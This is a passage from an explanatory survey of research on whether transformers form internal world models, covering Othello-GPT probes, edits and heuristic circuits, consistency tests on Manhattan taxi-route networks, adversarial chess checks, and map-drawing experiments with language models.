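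| Environment | Linear probe score | Index, linear edit | Index, gradient edit | Index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Looser placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Looser placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
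| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

The probe scores do not indicate which edits will work. The game with the perfect probe score is the one in which every edit fails, and a probe on an untrained network also scores 1.000 there. In that game, colour never varies independently of the square, so the training games contain no information about what should happen if a disc had the other colour. The network can predict perfectly without representing colour separately, so there may be nothing to edit.

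In the game with looser placement and no flips, the legal moves do depend on the colours of the discs, so the network must take colour into account in some form. Brodjian and colleagues found that an inverse map trained only on positions at the same move number as the edit reached an index of +0.86. The map worked at nearby moves by the same player but failed when the other player was to move. The network therefore responds to a representation of colour that the probes' directions don't control. An edit with a probe can fail because the experimenter found the wrong directions, even when the network uses the information.

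These results also help explain why standard Othello has been such a successful example. Flips make a disc's colour depend on the whole game, and the network has few ways to predict legal moves well without computing the board. In standard Othello, all three methods worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards, which agrees with the findings of Li and colleagues. The linear edit and the inverse map worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards.

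In Rayworld, the linear edit can make the probe's output match the new position exactly while barely changing the predicted row of brightness values. The inverse map works better, apparently because it writes a partly finished version of that row into the activations, rather than coordinates that the network then uses. Brodjian and colleagues drew this conclusion after passing activations from each layer straight to the output step, which produced a rough version of the next row after the third layer and most of it by the fifth. An experimenter can therefore control a network with a disc's coordinates even if the network never computes those coordinates itself.

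How experimenters describe the state affects the results here, as it did with disc colours in Othello. For the five-ray version, Brodjian and colleagues replaced exact positions with 14 categories based on how wide a disc appears and which rays it covers. With these categories, the linear edit reached +0.51 and the gradient edit +0.60. The network's activations seem to be organised around what the observer sees rather than where the discs are.

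Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern using the causal state, a concept from a theory of prediction called computational mechanics. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible predictions. Training does not push a network to keep distinctions that this summary leaves out. If the summary is simpler than the full state of the world, a probe may still decode the full state from other traces in the activations, but editing that state may not change the output as intended.

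They tested this by showing each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The network had to form its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, so it could no longer rely on a picture of the next frame prepared in advance. With eight rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for the linear edit and from −0.07 to +0.42 for the gradient edit. The gain disappeared when the final step had access to the whole history. With 128 rays the gain was smaller, so changing the viewpoint is not a complete solution.

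The linear probe on 128-ray Rayworld accounts for 87 percent of the variance in the discs' positions and velocities, close to the 91 percent for world places in Llama-2-70B, but it gives almost no control over the output. A similar R² for a map is therefore poor evidence that adding a latitude vector would change where the model places a city. However, language models face more varied demands than the fixed-view Rayworld networks, which should favour a representation of location that serves many purposes. Brodjian and colleagues tested only one architecture at one depth and measured only the next prediction, so their results don't show how often large language models have the same problem.

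## The internal steps that compute the board

The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose moves, but not how it computes that board. A person would replay the game, placing one disc at a time and flipping the discs it traps. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because each layer can use only what the previous layer computed at earlier moves. If the fifth layer finished the board for move 20, the sixth could use it to compute the board for move 21, and the eighth layer would reach only move 23. Replaying a 60-move game this way would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight, so it must compute much of the board in parallel. Researchers disagree about whether it uses a single procedure or many partial rules.

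### Empty squares

Which squares are empty is the easiest part of the board to compute, because the network only has to collect the moves so far, which its first layer does with attention. Each layer has eight attention heads, which multiply the information they copy by fixed matrices. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's vector by the matrices of the first-layer heads and compared the result with the probe's direction for "empty" on that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, so copying the move A4 pushes the activation strongly away from "A4 is empty".

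Before this attention step, the activation contains only the latest move and its number in the game, and a probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 76.8 percent accuracy. Right after the step, accuracy is 98.9 percent.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note based on 50 test games, reports that the first layer seems to have one "move detector" neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, active only on the move that fills that square. One attention head carries forward the move from one turn ago, and another the move from two turns ago. Other heads spread their attention over older moves, though the note does not check those cases one by one. Tracking which squares are blank is the best understood part of the computation, but it is weak evidence of a world model because it doesn't require knowing how discs flip.

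### Heads that follow one player

Five of the eight heads in the first layer attend only to every second move. Some attend to the moves of the player who has just moved, and others to the opponent's. The network can therefore track who placed each disc relative to the current turn without representing which player is black, which fits the success of the mine/yours labels.

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) found that the attention patterns of these heads hardly vary from game to game. This is a problem when a player passes, because a pass leaves no token in the move list. After a pass, a head that attends to every second earlier move assigns all moves before the pass to the wrong player, and other parts of the network have to compensate.

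Flips make it harder to work out who currently owns a disc. The network represents which discs the latest move flipped, and probes detect them more accurately with each of the first six layers. This signal is the difference between two successive boards, which would be most useful for replaying the game, so Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find it in a network that can't replay it.

Maar suggests that attention also copies each square's earlier owner forward, giving most weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. In one game, the network's board at move 18 had the wrong colour for D3, which a player had flipped at move 16. At move 19, attention in the second layer drew mainly on move 16 and restored the right colour. A neuron in the same layer then registered that move 19 had flipped D3 again.

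To test this account, Maar reduced the activations to a few directions, such as "flipped" and "mine", and passed them through the attention layers. Across 64,000 games, the result matched the full attention output on who owned a disc 81.8 percent of the time. Guessing between two owners would match about 50 percent of the time, so the account captures much of what attention does, but Maar calls it a rough approximation.

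### Legal moves settled before the board

If the network worked out the board first and the legal moves second, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which probes got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. They got each layer's predictions by applying the network's final prediction step directly to that layer's activation, skipping the later layers. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

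Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, since the network may not need them all. But the pattern remained when the researchers required only 90 percent of the squares to be correct, or only those that make each legal move possible. They suggest that late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves, the network takes shortcuts, such as combining "empty" with "surrounded by my discs".

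The model uses its internal board alongside these shortcuts, since editing that board still changes the predicted moves after move 30. Nanda and colleagues therefore propose that several circuits, groups of components that each carry out a computation, contribute to the same prediction. They also raise the possibility that early layers make a quick prediction, which later layers refine using the board.

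The comparison also depends on the probes, which become less accurate late in the game. The network may represent some squares in a form that it can use but the probes can't decode. In that case, part of the apparent delay would come from the probes.

### One rule in one column

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the rules that individual neurons follow. Their best guess is that the network computes the board with a "bag of independent heuristics", each limited to a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

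The main example involves A4, B4, C4 and D4, which run from the edge of the board to the centre. The rule is that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both full, then B4, C4 and D4 should all move towards "yours". If black plays A4, white moves next, so black discs are now "yours" and white discs are "mine".

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | What the rule favours | Correct labels after the move |
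|---|---|---|
| White, white, black | Yours, yours, yours | Yours, yours, yours |
| White, white, white, with no black disc to close the line | Yours, yours, yours | Mine, mine, mine |
| Empty, white, black | No change | Empty, mine, yours |

In the first case, the new disc traps two white discs and the rule is right. In the second, A4 is legal only because it traps discs in another direction, so the column doesn't flip and the rule is wrong about all three squares. In the third, the white disc on C4 doesn't flip because B4 is empty, and the rule does not apply.

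*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note that accompanies the post, traces this rule to one neuron in the second layer. The move detector for A4 activates it, and another first-layer neuron blocks it when B4 is empty. In 13 of the 50 test games, B4 or C4 did not become "yours" after a player took A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive, while in the other seven it was active and pushed the board in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the mistake, usually by the fourth or fifth layer.

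Even where the rule is right, it explains only part of a square's label. In one position, the network's label for C4 went from uncertain in the first layer to "yours", which was correct, in the second. The neuron supplied about 37 percent of that change, and about 60 percent of the neuron's activation came from the A4 move, so the rule explains 0.37 × 0.60, or about 22 percent, of the change. Two other neurons, which also push several squares in the column towards "yours", supplied another 30 percent. The label for a square therefore seems to be a sum of overlapping and sometimes mistaken contributions.

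Maar tested whether rules of this kind explain flips in general. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons that matched the flips the move should cause and fixed the others at their average values. The result matched the network's own changes no better than fixing every neuron did, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active. Maar calls this "mild evidence" against Lin and colleagues' account. But the test covers only one family of rules, and Maar warns that the code may contain a bug.

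### Neurons that detect legal moves

The evidence for rules is better in the later layers, where the network chooses moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. Neurons tied to a single move in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2 percent of all the patterns.

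Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers reduced the probability of its move by only 1.5 percent on average, perhaps because other neurons have the same function. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15 percent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities, because the network was trained on random games in which every legal move was equally likely.

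Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for neurons that follow simple rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from up to four yes/no tests of the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. A tree might predict, for instance, that a neuron is active when C1 is empty, D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine", which makes C1 a legal move along a diagonal. In the sixth layer, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45 percent.

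The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the predictions of their trees, but performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

In a more specific test, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that each make the same move legal. They switched off the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. The table gives averages for the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 area.

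| Effect on the move | Pattern with its neurons switched off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The damage was mostly specific to the chosen pattern, but in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways to predict these moves. The contrast was also weaker when they included the squares near the centre.

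The trees took the true board as input, and trees that used the outputs of board probes instead did about as well. A large share of the late neurons are therefore simple functions of the decoded board. This supports a two-stage account in which early layers compute the board and later layers use it to identify legal moves, even if the second stage is spread across many separate neurons.

### Features found without labels

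Probes and decision trees can only find properties that researchers think to describe. Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so they offer a partly independent check on whether the network represents the board square by square.

The first results were poor. An experiment in early 2024 trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on an Othello network and looked for features that matched the 180 square labels that linear probes could detect well. It found nine, all of which detected whether a square was empty. The network was also weak, and its top prediction was illegal about 5 percent of the time. Changes to the autoencoder and the use of earlier layers raised the count to 33.

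Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) applied a different test to features from the original Othello-GPT in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The earlier work had required one feature to detect every case of a square's label with few false alarms, according to *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*. Karvonen and colleagues also counted features that miss many cases, as long as they are right at least 95 percent of the time when active.

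Suppose a feature is active only when the opponent holds C3, C4 and C5, which is true in a fifth of the positions where the opponent holds C4. As a detector for C4, the feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.33. Five such features, each active in a different fifth of those positions, could together identify all of them. In the table, coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each disc colour on each square, and reconstruction is the F1 score for the board when all the reliable features contribute.

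| Decoder | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on Othello-GPT | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Features learned without labels contain nearly the whole board, although few of them correspond to a single square. The researchers still needed labelled games to work out what each feature indicates. The scores are the best from hundreds of autoencoders.

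Training penalises an autoencoder for each active feature, so one feature for a common row of three discs incurs a smaller penalty than three separate ones. The autoencoder's features may therefore combine squares even if the network represents them separately, which makes them weaker evidence for the patchwork account.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that early layers capture fixed properties such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers reflect changes to the discs. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer network on a 6 by 6 board and replaced the neurons in each layer with sparse features. Simple rules described 58.1 percent of the features in the first layer almost perfectly, but only 1.8 percent of those in the last.

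Singh and colleagues found the opposite trend, with most rule-based neurons in late layers. The two studies used different networks, units and standards of success, so they do not directly conflict. Zhang also found that 13 to 20 percent of the features could not be suitably described using the game properties available to the rules. How rule-like a network appears therefore seems to depend a good deal on which properties researchers let the rules use.

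### Detecting illegal moves

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied whether Othello-GPT's activations also reflect the rules of the game. They took real games and replaced one move with an illegal one of three kinds: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, or a move legal only for the other player. Linear probes on the activation at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 percent accuracy. Classifying moves as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds, the probes were 78 percent accurate, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

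Othello-GPT's training data contained no illegal moves, so the simpler probe may just detect that something unusual has happened. That would not explain how the other probe distinguishes the three kinds of illegal move. The other probe did worst on discs placed on full squares, although whether a square is full is the first thing the network computes. Training may not have led the network to represent repeated moves, since no square appears twice in a real game.

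Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures the distance between the activations at successive moves, which tends to be shorter than usual around an illegal move. Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, the detector ranked them correctly about 68 percent of the time, or 75 percent when it used features from one type of sparse autoencoder. These results are only correlations, and the researchers have not tested whether changing the activations along the probes' directions would make the network break a rule.

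Othello-GPT occasionally breaks the rules. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predicted probabilities, and 115 contained at least one illegal move. Lin and colleagues suggest that such errors could come from rare positions that the heuristics handle badly, since a program that applied the exact rules would make none.

### One algorithm or a patchwork

Many local rules can together form one algorithm. In a comment on the post by Lin and colleagues, one reader compared Othello-GPT to an electronic circuit that adds numbers quickly. Each part of the circuit performs a simple check on a few digits, and no part looks like addition. A program that loops over the board to find legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at the same time, an observer would see many small rules and no loop. The reader proposed that such a collection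 of rules counts as an algorithm if a short description can generate all of it.

Researchers could test this by looking for symmetry. The rule for A4 has seven counterparts, at A5, H4, H5, D1, E1, D8 and E8. If the network has nearly identical rules for all eight squares, a short description may generate them, but if each square has its own mixture of rules, the network is closer to a patchwork.

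Nanda expected a combination of the two, in which many early circuits together compute one world model and many late circuits use it. The evidence mostly fits this view. Early rules make mistakes that later layers correct, and many late neurons respond to simple patterns on the resulting board. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a network trained on Sudoku, where local checks use a structured internal record of the puzzle to enforce the rules. The main exception is the late-game shortcuts, which seem to find legal moves without the full board.

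Li and colleagues define a world model of Othello as essentially the current board, so a correct board would meet their standard however the network computed it. The picture of the board is misleading only if readers infer from it that the network has one general procedure for flipping discs, which nobody has found.

The difference matters most in unusual games. A general procedure would produce the right board from any legal list of moves, while a patchwork might fail on combinations that were rare in training. The successful edits to unreachable boards show that the later layers can find legal moves on a strange board, but the experimenter supplied that board, so the edits did not test whether the early layers could have computed it from the moves.

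## Whether models behave as if they had one consistent map

Researchers can also use a network's outputs, without decoding or editing its activations, to test whether it has one consistent board or map. A high rate of legal predictions is only weak evidence of consistency. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that gives every column a probability of one in seven on every turn contains no information about the board. But its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions, because a column is off limits only once it is full.

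### The same-state and different-state tests

Vafa and colleagues designed two tests for processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The state is whatever determines which sequences can follow. In Othello it is the current board position, and for a taxi it is the current intersection and the destination.

The same-state test, which the researchers call sequence compression, uses two histories that lead to the same state. They sample 30 continuations from the network after the first history, using only tokens with a probability above 1 percent. They then check whether every token in these continuations also has a probability above 1 percent after the second history. The pair scores 1 if all 30 continuations pass and 0 if any fails.

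The different-state test, or sequence distinction, compares two histories that lead to different states. The researchers look for the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of continuations the network distinguishes in this way that are in fact legal after the first history and illegal after the second.

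If four intersections form a square block, a taxi can get from the northwest corner to the southeast corner by driving east and then south, or south and then east. If the network gives a further move east a probability of 5 percent after the first route and 0.3 percent after the second, the pair of routes fails the same-state test. Now suppose that exactly four short sequences of turns are possible from one corner but not from another. If the network distinguishes the two corners by five sequences, including three of the real four, its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5.

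A network needs to pass both tests, because a network that gave the same predictions after every history would get a perfect same-state score without tracking anything.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

To apply the tests to a real map, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of moves in eight compass directions, such as N or SW. The transformers never receive a map or intersection coordinates.

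The researchers built three training sets. For the first, they computed the shortest path between the start and end points of real taxi rides from early 2014. For the second, they randomly varied the length of each street to imitate traffic. The third consisted of random walks.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Probe accuracy, current intersection | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
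|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks do very well on ordinary measures. Their top-ranked next move is legal nearly 100 percent of the time, and 96 to 99 percent of their routes between new pairs of places are valid. For the first network, 97 percent of routes are the shortest possible. But the networks trained on shortest paths fail both consistency tests. The one trained on random walks distinguishes different places almost perfectly but fails on half of the same-state pairs.

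The same-state test is strict, because one unlikely turn in any of the 30 continuations fails the pair. If each continuation had 30 turns and each turn passed 99.9 percent of the time independently, about 41 percent of pairs would pass. The score depends on the threshold for accepting a turn. With a threshold of 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the random-walk network scores 0.79 on the same-state test, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.97. With a threshold of 10 percent, it scores 0.16 on the same-state test. No threshold tested gives perfect scores on every measure, but the network may be closer to consistency than the main figures suggest.

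### Drawing streets from the network's routes

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes imply. This picture needs no probe, because it comes entirely from behaviour:

1. Sample 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations and have the network generate a route for each.
2. Draw the intersections in their true positions, without any streets.
3. Follow each route and draw every real street that it uses.
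4. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, add a false street in that direction. Of the intersections within half a mile, choose the one that lets the route continue longest.
5. Abandon the route if the intersection already has four streets and has no room for another.

The map for the random-walk network contains many streets that could not exist. Some leave an intersection towards the northwest but lead to a place further east, and others would have to be flyovers crossing several blocks. These contradictions are easy to see because of how the map is drawn. If a street goes south to an intersection that is really in the north, the researchers draw a curve that sets off south and loops back.

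Every false street on the map comes from an error, and the map combines the errors from thousands of routes. A network that picks a legal turn 99.9 percent of the time will make at least one illegal turn on about 9 percent of 90-turn routes. A probe's accuracy, by contrast, is an average over single positions on ordinary routes, so the same network can have a probe accuracy of 99 percent and a tangled street map.

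To test whether the network had the right map and only made occasional slips, the researchers took correct routes, changed a random direction in as many of them as the network got wrong, and drew a map from the result. This map was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes, so the network's errors are not just random.

This control doesn't rule out a network that has a good map but loses track of its position. If a driver with a perfect map thinks they are one avenue east of their true position, all their later turns will fit the wrong avenue. The drawing method would add a false street to that avenue, because this lets the route continue longest. In the control, the later turns still fit the true route, so the false streets tend to be short.

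The method also compounds errors. It failed to fit 1,987 of the random-walk network's 6,400 routes onto the map, although only about 1,280 were invalid, so the false streets must have blocked several hundred valid routes. Random pairs of places are also harder than the routes in training. On random pairs, the share of valid routes fell from over 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent, depending on the network. But the maps were still incoherent when the researchers sampled pairs the same way as in training.

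### Detours

An inconsistent map matters in practice if it makes a network fragile. Vafa and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a valid way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid when the replacements were random.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
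|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path network seems to fail after almost any detour. Its training routes have about 38 turns on average, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about 32 percent of routes would contain at least one. The network failed on 31 percent. A shortest path never contains a detour, so the network had no examples of how to recover from one. The random-walk network recovers very well until most of its turns are replaced. When 75 percent of its turns were replaced with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, 51 percent of its routes were still valid.

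### An accurate map inside the same network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and reached a very different conclusion. They found a direction for each intersection and could decode 99.6 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy on new rides.

To find out whether the network also represents the streets, the researchers added the direction for one intersection to the activations, gave the network a legal move and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. Guessing among more than 4,500 intersections would almost never succeed. The network also uses these directions. When the researchers moved its internal position next to the destination, its next move completed the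 trip in at least one test case for most intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to errors in how the network represents its current position. It represents thousands of intersections as directions in a small part of the residual stream, so these directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the direction for a wrong one can become more active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are 50 times as common in the map-drawing test as in training. In the four main kinds of failure, removing the interference cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 percent.

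This interference is often harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so a network that confuses two of them will usually still make a legal turn. It can then recover its position from the earlier turns.

The researchers also re-examined the same-state test. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had the correct intersection after both histories. When they moved the destination further away but kept the histories the same, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test therefore partly measures how well the network handles long, unusual routes, rather than whether it identifies two routes as having reached the same place.

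Vafa and colleagues' map of this network emphasises its errors. Beckmann and colleagues' map shows the real streets, coloured by how highly the correct next intersection ranked, so it would look like Manhattan even if the rankings were poor. Their numerical results and interventions are better evidence than their map, and make it likely that the network has a mostly accurate map but tracks its position unreliably.

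Vafa and colleagues say that a network has recovered a world model only if it accepts exactly the sequences that the rules allow. The random-walk network fails that standard, whatever causes its errors. It comes much closer to meeting a standard based on internal representations, such as that of Li and colleagues. The detailed analysis of the random-walk network's activations gives no reason to discount the errors of the shortest-path networks, which fail far more often.

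### The effect of training

The two original Othello-GPT networks differ even more than the taxi networks do. Vafa and colleagues gave them pairs of openings that lead to the same board and pairs that lead to different boards.

| Version of Othello-GPT | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall | Legal games with 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
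| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The championship network's poor scores are not entirely due to flaws in the network. It learned to predict people's moves, and the order of moves leading to a board may contain information about how the players play, so different predictions for the same board could be correct. A threshold of 1 percent also can't distinguish moves the network treats as illegal from legal moves it gives a low probability because they are bad. The objection about move order doesn't apply to the random-walk taxi network, because the next step of a random walk doesn't depend on the route so far when the two routes being compared have the same length, as they do in the test.

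The replaced moves are stronger evidence against a consistent map, because after them the network chose moves that were actually illegal. Without replacements, all its games were legal, although its top prediction is illegal about 5 percent of the time on real championship games. Presumably it does well when its own moves keep it in familiar positions.

Random games and random walks cover many more situations than expert games and shortest paths do, which probably explains much of the difference. But the synthetic network also trained on over 100 times as many games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Cao and colleagues found that the average probability even this network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58.

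The training objective also affects how consistent a model's map is. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so next-token prediction doesn't force it to summarise the past in one consistent state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a small network that predicts the transformer's next activation from its current one and the next token. This pushes the transformer to put everything it needs for later predictions into each activation. On the Manhattan random walks, it improved the same-state score and produced a street map closer to the real one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several tokens ahead improves its same-state score and its handling of detours, even on the shortest-path data. The original failures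 therefore don't show a fixed limit on what transformers can learn from routes.

### Opponents that search for mistakes

Random detours may miss a network's weak points. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* describes a search for them in 24 chess networks. The researchers call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample proves a network unsound. Their strongest adversary plays white against the network. On each turn, it tries every legal move and picks the one that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

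None of the networks was sound. One trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86 percent of the time in ordinary test games, but failed in 97 percent of games against this adversary. Both results can hold because the adversary can compare dozens of positions on every turn and needs only one failure per game, and games lasted about 50 moves on average.

A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust, failing in just under 40 percent of games that started from openings in its training data. When the researchers started from 60 random legal moves instead, the failure rate rose to 86 percent. Like the championship Othello network, this network relies partly on staying in familiar positions.

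These failure rates overstate how often the networks represent the board incorrectly, because they also count wrong predictions that the game is over. Against the strongest adversary, the network trained on random games played an illegal move in 44.5 percent of games, which accounts for less than half of its failures. Illegal moves made up an even smaller share for the network trained on human games in a milder test, where white played the network's own preferred moves. It failed in 28.7 percent of these games but made an illegal move in only 3.0 percent. About 70 percent of the human games in its training data end early, usually because a player resigns, so predicting the end of a game may reflect human habits more than an incorrect board.

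The researchers also found that networks trained to predict the whole set of legal moves suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. They conclude that these networks do not represent the board independently of the game's length. A simpler explanation may be that networks of this design have a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors beyond that length.

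### What a network assumes in a new task

A network might track the board well enough to predict moves but not use that information when it learns something else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning networks (training them further on a small set of new examples).

For Othello, the researchers assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, so openings that led to the same board shared a label. They fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples and recorded its predictions for other openings, then repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network generalises from the board, its predictions should always agree for two openings that reach the same board and often differ for openings that reach different boards. The researchers scored each property from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1, for a perfect one.

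A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was no better than an untrained one at treating the same board alike (scores of 0.70 and 0.71), and it was worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 and 0.84). In four other network designs, learning Othello first improved the score for treating the same board alike but lowered the score for distinguishing different boards.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, even the incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct board. Beckmann and colleagues later similarly found that intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions in the taxi network.

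A network can represent the board accurately and still score low at distinguishing boards. If it represents each square separately, two boards that differ by one disc will produce similar activations, and a network fine-tuned on only 100 examples will tend to give them the same label. This explanation works less well for the failure to treat identical boards alike.

The same paper also gives evidence that the networks learn about the board. The researchers fine-tuned them to predict simple facts about it, such as whether black or white had more discs. The transformer already trained to predict Othello moves was 95.6 percent accurate, compared with 75.4 percent for one without that training. It also did better at predicting whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half. Learning to predict moves therefore helps with other questions about the board, even if the network doesn't use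 the whole board as the basis for every new task.

In the paper's best-known experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one based on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

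However, predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about forces. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers that can look back over a long stretch of an orbit learn its geometry, while those that see only a short stretch learn a model based on forces. The paper also attributes part of the original failure to a poor internal map of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so their network had to learn which ones were close together. The paper corrects this with general assumptions, such as that nearby positions should have similar representations. The original network may have had a good partial model of orbits other than the force-based one they tested for.

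### Tests on language models

Most of these networks are small and trained on only one game or city, so their failures may not apply to large language models. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper includes one test on general models. In it, three people sit in three seats, and each statement rules out some arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it scored only 0.21 when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible. The eight models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

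In the 2025 paper, the researchers gave three newer models, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them, then asked for the missing values. The models mostly did badly. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models may have known Newton's law but failed to recognise and apply it in this setting. All the models in both tests are far less capable than current ones, so these scores are limited evidence about language models today.

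For *how does a blind model see the earth*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a user called henry mapped language models' answers when given a latitude and longitude and asked whether the location was over land or water. A map with one point every two degrees takes 16,200 questions. If a model gave "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, henry coloured the point for a 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent, chance of land. For models that don't reveal their probabilities, henry usually asked each question four times and used the share of "Land" answers.

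Larger models generally drew better maps. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, labelled everywhere as land. At 7 billion parameters, the map showed separate blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and still larger models produced recognisable continents. Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, picked out Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the better results.

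The experimenter chooses the grid but doesn't train a decoder on true coordinates, so the shapes of the continents come from the model's answers. In this respect, the maps are better evidence of what a model can use than maps decoded from activations, but they are harder to compare because henry chose not to score them.

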